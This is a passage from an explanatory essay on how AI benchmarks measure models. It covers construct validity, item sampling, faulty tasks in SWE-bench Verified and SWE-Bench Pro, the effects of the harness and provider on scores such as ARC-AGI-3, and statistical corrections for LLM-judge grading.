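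Their main example is the claim that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores on a personality questionnaire are close to people's. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the scorer reverses the answers to the second kind. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 for the first statement and a 2 for the second, which averages to 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model can appear to have a human-like personality by giving the same answer every time.

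A better check is measurement invariance, which requires that test takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In the simple version that Sühr and colleagues use, the answer to item *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait, α_i is a baseline, ε_i is noise, and λ_i (the "loading") is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose λ is 0.8 for "I am talkative" among people, so that someone one unit more extraverted answers 0.8 points higher on average. If λ were 0.1 among models, you could infer almost nothing about a model's extraversion from a high answer, even if models and people had the same average. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't vary in the same patterns as people's.

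Invariance can fail between models too. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average much more than extra training on chemistry, but it would be absurd to say that the law training had made the model more generally intelligent. Sühr and colleagues accept using benchmarks to rank models and track progress, but they object to calling the scores measurements of human-like traits.

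This conflicts less with Freiesleben than it seems to, because he borrows a human theory, not human tests. He warns against giving models an established intelligence test, because its questions may be in their training data. Sühr and colleagues also recommend networks, and say that anyone who claims to measure "machine intelligence" should show that the measure fits the network psychologists have established for human intelligence. Both papers imply that a developer who uses a human word should give readers evidence relating the measure to the word's human meaning.

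Sühr and colleagues want to start with new constructs, some of which may have no human counterpart, that describe how models differ. Freiesleben prefers to start with the human theory and revise it, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the evaluator intends. His argument is strongest for claims addressed to the public. An engineer comparing two models has less need for a human term, and could measure something narrower, such as how quickly accuracy falls as problems require more steps.

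### A narrow claim and a broad claim from one score

Many useful claims don't mention a construct, so most of this dispute doesn't apply to them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure that starts from the claim. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a construct or about a criterion, which can be measured directly. The evaluator then states the claim exactly and sets out the evidence. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

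The Olympiad score of 15 out of 20 is one of their examples. They consider two claims that someone might base on such results:

- Narrow claim: the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook accurately.
- Broad claim: the model has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. The table applies them to both claims, with some details added.

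| Kind of validity | For the narrow claim | For the broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content: do the tasks cover what the claim is about? | Do the problems use the techniques in the textbook? | Do they cover what experts do, including choosing which questions to pursue? |
| Criterion: does the score predict an outcome or agree with an accepted standard? | Do models with higher Olympiad scores answer more textbook questions correctly? | Does the score predict success at work that requires expert reasoning? |
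| Construct: does the score reflect the property and not something else? | Not needed if there is direct evidence about textbook questions | Does the score agree with other tests of mathematical reasoning, and can it be separated from memory? |
| External: does the result hold in other settings? | Does it hold for other textbooks and question formats? | Does it hold for unfamiliar problems and other areas of mathematics? |
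| Consequential: what happens when people act on the claim? | Do students learn mistakes from the model? | Do employers replace mathematicians with a model that can't do their work? |

The best evidence for the narrow claim is to give the model the textbook questions. That test directly measures what the claim is about, so the evaluator mainly has to check content and external validity, rather than criterion or construct validity. If the evaluator has only the published Olympiad score, results from other models can help. Suppose 30 models have taken both tests, and every one that scored between 65% and 85% on the Olympiad problems answered at least 90% of the textbook questions correctly. That would be good evidence for the narrow claim, provided the new model resembles those 30. But if all 30 had nearly the same Olympiad score, the data couldn't show whether Olympiad scores predict textbook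 scores.

Salaudeen and colleagues think the narrow claim may be reasonable even without such data, because Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. I doubt this, since the contest is for school pupils and its problems don't require university mathematics. A model could do well on them without having learned what an eigenvalue is. The claim may still be true, because most models that solve Olympiad problems have probably also trained on textbooks. But the evaluator should rely on the comparison between models rather than the content of the problems.

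The broad claim needs all five kinds of evidence, but construct validity matters most here. It requires that the subskills in the test fit together as the theory of mathematical reasoning predicts, that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, such as experts' assessments, and that scores don't merely track something else, such as memory for published solutions. Evaluators need a network to specify what those relations should be, and Salaudeen and colleagues think that AI researchers mostly lack one. Because the claim also compares the model with a "human expert", the evaluator would need evidence that the problems measure the same ability in both, even if the model and a professor each solved 15 of the 20 problems.

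Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same procedure to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find reasonable support for the claim that a model can answer such questions, because experts wrote them, though some topics may be missing. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, a developer would also need to show that GPQA scores predict performance on other assessments, such as graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning has much weaker support, because a high score might come from specialized knowledge or memorization. They considered only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, so later studies could strengthen any of these claims.

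## Choosing tasks that represent the property

GPQA could have included thousands of other hard science questions. The items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, so its makers have to define that set and then decide how to choose from it.

Suppose the firm in the coding example has a log of the 10,000 programming requests its engineers handled last year. Of these, 70% were bug fixes, 20% were new features and 10% were database migrations, which move stored data into a new layout. The firm wants 200 of these requests for a benchmark.

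In random sampling, every request has the same chance of selection. This gives 20 migrations on average, but the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4, so the firm could easily end up with 14 or 26. Stratified sampling removes this variation: the firm divides the log by kind of request and draws a fixed number from each, say 140, 40 and 20.

It could also draw equal numbers of each kind of task, to learn more about migrations, as long as it then weights the results by how common each kind is. Suppose model A completes 90% of bug fixes, 65% of features and 40% of migrations, while model B completes 75% of each. A's weighted score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.1 × 40% = 80%, against 75% for B. Without the weights, A would average 65%, and B would appear better for the firm's work.

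In targeted sampling, someone deliberately picks certain kinds of items. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the whole list it would solve, because Bloom chose partly for difficulty. A random sample of 68 would have supported such an estimate, but might have included many problems that mathematicians don't care about.

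Criterion sampling selects requests by a rule, such as "every request that came with an automated test". The rule is easy to check and repeat, but it can bias the sample, since engineers may write tests mostly for problems they understand well. Finally, the firm could use convenience sampling, such as downloading 200 exercises from a tutorial site instead of using its log. It would then need separate evidence that the exercises resemble its work.

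### Missing skills and irrelevant ones

Both of Messick's threats arise when evaluators choose items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates construct underrepresentation with a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a US mathematics contest for school pupils. Pupils take AIME without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes when the same method involves large numbers.

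Construct-irrelevant variance often comes from formatting, as with the markers that B left out. Many benchmarks accept answers only in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for structured data. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. If another model solves 150 coding tasks under the strict rule and 165 when it may correct only its formatting, then 15 of its original failures were due to formatting rather than programming.

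GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure reasoning. The GSM8K paper gave its model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not affect the score. Bean and colleagues suggest building this help into the benchmark by letting models answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24, which the scoring program then evaluates. The same change would be bad for a test of arithmetic, because calculation is the skill being measured.

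Evaluators also leave out some tasks because they are hard to grade. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. A program must be able to check each answer, so the answers are exact numbers or objects like matrices and symbolic expressions. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that this restriction makes the problems different in kind from others in mathematics. Much of what mathematicians do is prove things, and a model can get the right number without a proof. The Erdős benchmark avoids this problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

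### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked at how well benchmark makers handle such choices. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences) at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't seem to introduce a relevant benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

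One expert answered a list of questions about each paper, and a second expert reviewed a random 46 of the papers. Their average agreement, measured by a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, was .524. If two reviewers give the same answer a fraction *p* of the time to a question with *k* options, then

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by guessing, and 1 when they always agree. A value of .524 would mean that two reviewers give the same answer on about 76% of papers for a yes-or-no question, and about 64% for a question with four options. That is moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages below don't mean much.

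Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, like writing a working database query for a user's question. Exam-style questions and similar stand-ins appeared in 36.9%, and artificial tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, in 40.7%.

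The next table shows how the makers chose their items. Many used more than one method, so the first column adds up to more than 100%.

| Sampling method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random or stratified | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Of the benchmarks, 39.3% used convenience sampling, including 12.3% that relied on it entirely and 27.0% that used it as part of their strategy. Many benchmarks (42.6%) took at least some items from earlier ones. Reusing items can carry gaps in the old sample into the new test, and it raises the chance that models have already seen the items in training.

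Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. They counted 53.4% as offering some evidence that their benchmark measures what it should, but their standard was generous. It was enough, for example, to suggest that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks for similar things.

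The review describes academic practice up to 2024, and the screening model may have wrongly excluded some papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which can be among the most influential. OpenAI released one of these, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and for a while most AI developers reported scores on it.

### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

Evaluators can choose a representative set of tasks and still write some of them badly. SWE-bench uses real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the written request and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. It passes if the changed code passes hidden tests, which come from the developers' own fix.

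The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so other correct solutions may fail them. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of these 500 were faulty. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

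In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required some detail of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a program use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one.

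OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, one of its models, didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% of them were faulty. That percentage can't be extended to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so faults of this kind should be much more common among these tasks than among the other 362. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500. This is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the rest.

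Choosing tasks for an audit because models failed them also hides the opposite fault, a test so weak that it accepts wrong solutions. Models tend to pass such a test, so the task never enters the audit. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Such a sample can show how often graders wrongly fail an agent, but not how often they wrongly pass one.

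OpenAI could have fixed both problems by also auditing a random sample of the other 362 tasks. If engineers had examined 100 of them and found ten faulty, they would have estimated about 36 faulty tasks among the 362, and a fault rate of (82 + 36) / 500 ≈ 24% for the whole benchmark. This is stratified sampling again, with the originally audited tasks as one group and the rest as another.

The denominator makes an even bigger difference in a later study of MMLU, the set of multiple-choice questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers ran 12 models on 5,406 questions. The 63 questions with wrong answer keys make up 91% of the 69 disputed questions, but only 1.2% of the full 5,406.

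OpenAI's sample was well suited to a narrower question, though. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The failed tasks were the right ones to examine for this purpose, and OpenAI found that a large share of the failures had other causes.

### How faulty items change scores

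If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. The limit isn't firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by project details it had seen in training. Near the limit, a higher score may therefore reflect that exposure rather than better programming.

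Weak tests have the opposite effect and put a floor under the scores. Suppose that 20 of the firm's 200 tasks reject every solution, ten accept anything, and 170 are sound. A model that can solve a share *p* of the sound tasks will pass

170p + 10

A perfect programmer passes 180 of the 200 tasks (90%), and a model that can't program passes 10 (5%). Models that solve 90% and 80% of sound tasks pass 163 and 146, a gap of 17 tasks. The gap would be 20 if all 200 tasks were sound.

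The two kinds of fault can also cancel out in the average. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-writing benchmark, audited its tests and then regraded 1,890 stored results without rerunning any model. 83 passes became fails and 87 fails became passes. The number of passes rose by only four although 9.0% of the grades had changed, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would have thought the old tests were fine.

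### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 longer public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

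Here the percentages do refer to the whole benchmark, because the filter covered all of it. They could still be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter let through, and some of those may be broken. The faults ranged from trivial to serious. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two. The engineers also named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Outsiders can't check these judgements because, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published no labels for individual tasks.

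Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later made a more thorough repair in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, changing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89, or 66% in total. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests and read their results, and 15 tasks got new wording that fixed no defect, so the 66% shouldn't be read as the share of tasks that had been graded wrongly. But 119 of the repairs added a requirement that the hidden tests had checked and the task hadn't stated. When an engineer revised a description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the revision went in only if that solution passed.

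One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. Models reported an application as "Sample.app", a reasonable reading of the instructions, but the hidden test required "Sample". Every system that Dan and colleagues tried had failed the task. With an added instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they tested solved it. On the repaired benchmark, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the tasks. The repairs don't explain all of the rise in scores since July, because part of it comes from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks. Still, the small number of remaining failures suggests that many earlier ones had more to do with the tasks than with the models.

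### How much an audit can miss

Audits also depend on how well the auditors find faults. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample of FrontierMath problems, the right design for estimating an error rate, found errors in about one in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

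The benchmark had grown and changed since 2024, so some of the difference may be real, but it is unlikely that all of it is. When a problem takes a specialist days to solve, reviewers can easily overlook a mistake in the answer, and random sampling does not prevent this. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected set, with similar rankings.

Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, also left rankings mostly unchanged. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the tasks, although the benchmark's makers had reviewed it carefully before release. Twelve of the 28 had gone wrong at least partly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Across 19 agents, the repairs moved scores by up to 12 percentage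 points and positions by up to three places, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958. The faulty version could still have shown roughly which agents were strong, but it could have misled a buyer choosing between two neighbors in the ranking.

Buchanan and colleagues also audited 34 randomly chosen tasks from an 80-task draft of another benchmark. People checked all 34, including those the AI auditors had passed. They confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks the AI auditors had flagged and found further faults the AI auditors had missed. At least 35% of the sample was therefore faulty. The sample was random, so this is also a reasonable estimate for the whole draft, though a rough one with only 34 tasks.

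An evaluator who finds a faulty item can repair it or discard it. Discarding it takes less work but changes the sample. Of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench, 19 were classed as hard, so removing them would have left an easier benchmark. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests were too weak and their engineers weren't writing new tests. If changes that are hard to test are also hard to program, the cleaned benchmark has too few hard tasks.

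## Running and scoring the test

Suppose the firm has repaired its 200 coding tasks and now wants a score for model A. It still has to choose a harness, model settings, a hosting company and a compute limit, and then grade the output. Any of these choices can move the score by more than the five points that separate A from B.

### The model and everything around it

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 of the GPQA science questions, is about as simple to run as a benchmark can be. The model reads a question and picks one of four answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looked at four popular programs for running it and found several different prompts and three different temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word.)

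When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated this range as an effect of configuration, but left out that the differences weren't statistically significant. Six percentage points on 198 questions is about 12 answers, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the set-up.

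The harness matters much more when the model is an agent, because it supplies the agent's tools as well as its instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. By comparison, the best score on that benchmark rose six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

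Evaluators also have to decide who runs the model. Several companies usually host the same open model, and its score can depend on which one the evaluator uses, though in principle the answers should be equally good from all of them. The Decoder points out that Epoch AI's chart for one such model, GLM-4.6, shows about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others sent back empty or shortened answers. One ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning level whichever level Epoch AI requested, because the setting never reached the model.

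Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. It doesn't do this for the scores it normally publishes. The low scores for GLM-4.6 therefore partly measure the reliability of the provider's service. That is useful to a firm planning to buy from that provider, but it's no reason to think the model is worse at science. Epoch AI also found that providers served newer models worse than established ones, so evaluations are least dependable just after a release, when people most want them.

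Technical problems can also change which tasks count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested two of its models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484. A score of 80% on 477 tasks could correspond to a score from 76% to 81% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so it isn't simply the percentage of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

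The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses "compaction", which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it. The table below gives the score and cost (to the nearest $100) at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

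| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

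Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with the maximum in the Standard harness. Surprisingly, more reasoning effort made the whole test cheaper in the Provider Adapter, and the maximum was cheapest in both harnesses. The same budget can therefore allow quite different amounts of testing, depending on the harness. If ARC Prize had capped spending at $20,000 per run, four of the Provider Adapter runs would have finished, but none of the Standard runs.

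OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping its reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

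ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when all of them have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with those features, while the 62.7% is more useful to a researcher comparing models from several companies, provided the other models also ran in the Standard harness.

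OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9%, and many reports mistakenly compared it with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too. The comparison implies a gain of 92 points, but the gain within the Standard harness was 55, and the other 37 points came from changing the harness. The 55-point gain is still huge, and the newer model probably deserves the credit for most of it.

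### Fixed conditions or best effort

Many evaluators test every model under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety, for example, runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro through one simple harness that offers only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch AI publishes its task definitions and uses an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) for several benchmarks. Others can then see what the models had to work with, and nobody can raise one model's score by tuning the setup for it more than for the rest.

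But a fixed harness can suit some models better than others. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one, which was presumably the same for every model.

The alternative is to try to get the best performance out of each system. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it's especially important when someone wants to rule out a dangerous capability, since failure in one set-up is weak evidence. For the coding example, elicitation might go like this:

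1. Set aside 40 practice tasks that are not among the 200 in the test.
2. Run A on them and read its failures, looking for problems such as a missing tool, a rejected format or a time limit that is too short.
3. Fix those problems, then try other prompts, more reasoning and more attempts until further work stops helping.
4. Freeze the best set-up and run it once on the 200 test tasks.
5. Publish the set-up, the score, and how much time and money went into both.

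Choosing the set-up on the test itself, instead of on the practice tasks, would inflate the score. Suppose the firm tries 20 equally good set-ups on the 200 tasks, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly four points too high. Epoch AI warns that evaluators risk this kind of inflation when they customize a harness for each model.

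Best effort also has no clear stopping point. If engineers spend a month on A and an afternoon on B, a higher score for A may reflect the extra time. Epoch AI advises using a standard harness to compare models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. This seems right, but a firm choosing which system to buy has a different purpose. It should mainly test A and B in the set-up it would deploy, with about as much tuning as its own engineers would do.

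### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade is exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. This costs little to run and gives the same mark every time, but it may reject "1/2" when the stored answer is "0.5". *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a review of tests for agents, found such string-matching problems in WebArena, a test of website tasks. It also found outdated reference solutions in OSWorld, a test of computer use. More than half of the benchmarks it reviewed had some implementation flaw.

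Unit tests, the automatic checks in the coding example, measure what a program does, not how its code is worded. But badly written tests cause errors like those in SWE-bench Verified.

Neither method can grade an essay or a business plan. The best graders for such open-ended work are usually people who know the subject. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, reaches the same conclusion but acknowledges that another group of experts would give different scores. Adding new models also becomes harder over time because the original experts may no longer be available. If new experts grade only the new models, a difference in scores could come from the change of graders rather than a difference in quality.

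Evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge may compare two answers and name the better one, or give a single answer a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) discusses the drawbacks of each. Comparing every pair of models takes 45 comparisons per question for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring answers singly takes much less work, but the scores may miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes.

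Judges also have known biases. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that write long research reports, mentions that judges may favor longer answers, certain writing styles and systems that resemble themselves, and that the order of the answers can affect the verdict. The order effect is fairly easy to correct by running each comparison in both orders. If A and B are equally good but the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, A will win 60% of comparisons when it always goes first, and 50% when each comparison is run in both orders.

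Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that correcting for length helps when the extra words add nothing. But on a set of real summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the same correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that a corrected judge may also call a tie when one answer is moderately better. Evaluators need some human grades to know whether a correction has removed a bias or a real difference in quality.

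### How much human grading a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even high agreement between an LLM judge and human graders doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models. People often defend an LLM judge by reporting this agreement.

Suppose an evaluator uses a judge's answers as the key for 100 true-or-false questions, and the judge is right about 84 of them. Models C and D both get those 84 right. C also gets four of the other 16 right and D gets ten, so their true scores are 88 and 94. But the key is wrong on those 16 questions, so a model gets a mark there only when it repeats the judge's mistake. C therefore scores 84 + 12 = 96 and D scores 84 + 6 = 90, which puts the better model second.

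This example assumes that both models are right whenever the judge is, which is only roughly true of real models. In a more realistic trial, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers about 79% of MMLU questions correctly, to grade ten of the strongest models of the time. Its grades badly disturbed the models' ranking but didn't reverse it. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement can make any model's score 15 points too high or too low, so two models must differ by more than 30 points for their order to be certain.

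Evaluators can correct the judge with a small number of human grades. For example, a judge might pass 78% of 10,000 replies. Experts and the judge then both grade another 200 replies, and the judge passes 80% while the experts pass 74%. The judge's pass rate seems to be six points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average, but the six-point estimate comes from only 200 replies and may be some way off.

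Dorner and colleagues found a limit on how many human grades such methods can save. If the judge's grades are correct no more often than the answers of the model it is judging, no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of human grades by more than half, however many replies the judge grades. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 expert grades would still need at least 500.

The number of human grades a judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and the true ones. At best, the judge reduces the number needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of what it was, and under the condition above ρ² can't exceed 0.5. For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge correctly marks 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the judge will fail 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Half of its fails are mistakes, although it agrees with the experts 90%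 of the time. Here ρ² is about 0.39, so the evaluator would still need about 610 human grades instead of 1,000.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a confidence level instead of only a pass or fail helped a little. Judges have improved a lot since 2024, but so have the models they grade, and the result depends only on how the two compare.

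Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model being tested could reduce the number of human grades needed by up to three-quarters. This is one reason to use the newer judges that *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys, which check the work in explicit steps instead of just reading it and giving a verdict. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit covers any cheap grader, including poorly instructed crowdworkers.

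### Correcting for the grader's errors

Let's say the firm replaces its automatic checks with an LLM judge, which passes 160 of A's programs and 150 of B's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct programs that the judge passes.
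- Specificity is the share of incorrect programs that the judge fails.

The judge's passes are a mixture of correct programs that it recognized and incorrect ones that it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This works as long as the judge does better than chance, which means that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If sensitivity is 0.98 and specificity is 0.70, the corrected scores are

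- for A: (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.68 = 73.5%
- for B: (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.68 = 0.45 / 0.68 = 66.2%

A wrote about 147 correct programs. The judge passed 144 of those, along with 16 of the 53 incorrect ones. It inflated both models' scores, but B's slightly more because B wrote more incorrect programs. Correcting for this widens the gap from five points to 7.4.

The models' ranking can also change even if the judge's marks for both stay the same. Suppose A's incorrect programs look more convincing than B's, with tidy comments and confident explanations, and the judge catches only half of them. The judge's specificity on A's programs is then 0.50, and A's true rate is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.48 = 62.5%. B's true rate is still 66.2%, so B now ranks higher.

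The firm therefore needs to measure the judge's errors for each model separately. It can do this with a calibration set, a sample of programs that both the judge and human experts grade. Twenty incorrect programs from each model would be too few, since a difference between specificities of 0.70 and 0.50 could easily arise by chance. A hundred from each would usually be enough to detect that difference.

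Uncertainty about the judge also makes the corrected score less precise. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for it:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n test items, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect programs, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. With 100 programs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for A's corrected rate of 73.5% is about ±9 points. The usual interval for the uncorrected 80% is narrower, at about ±5.5 points, but it is centered on a biased estimate. If the firm had unlimited test tasks but the same calibration set, the corrected interval would still be about ±4.6 points.

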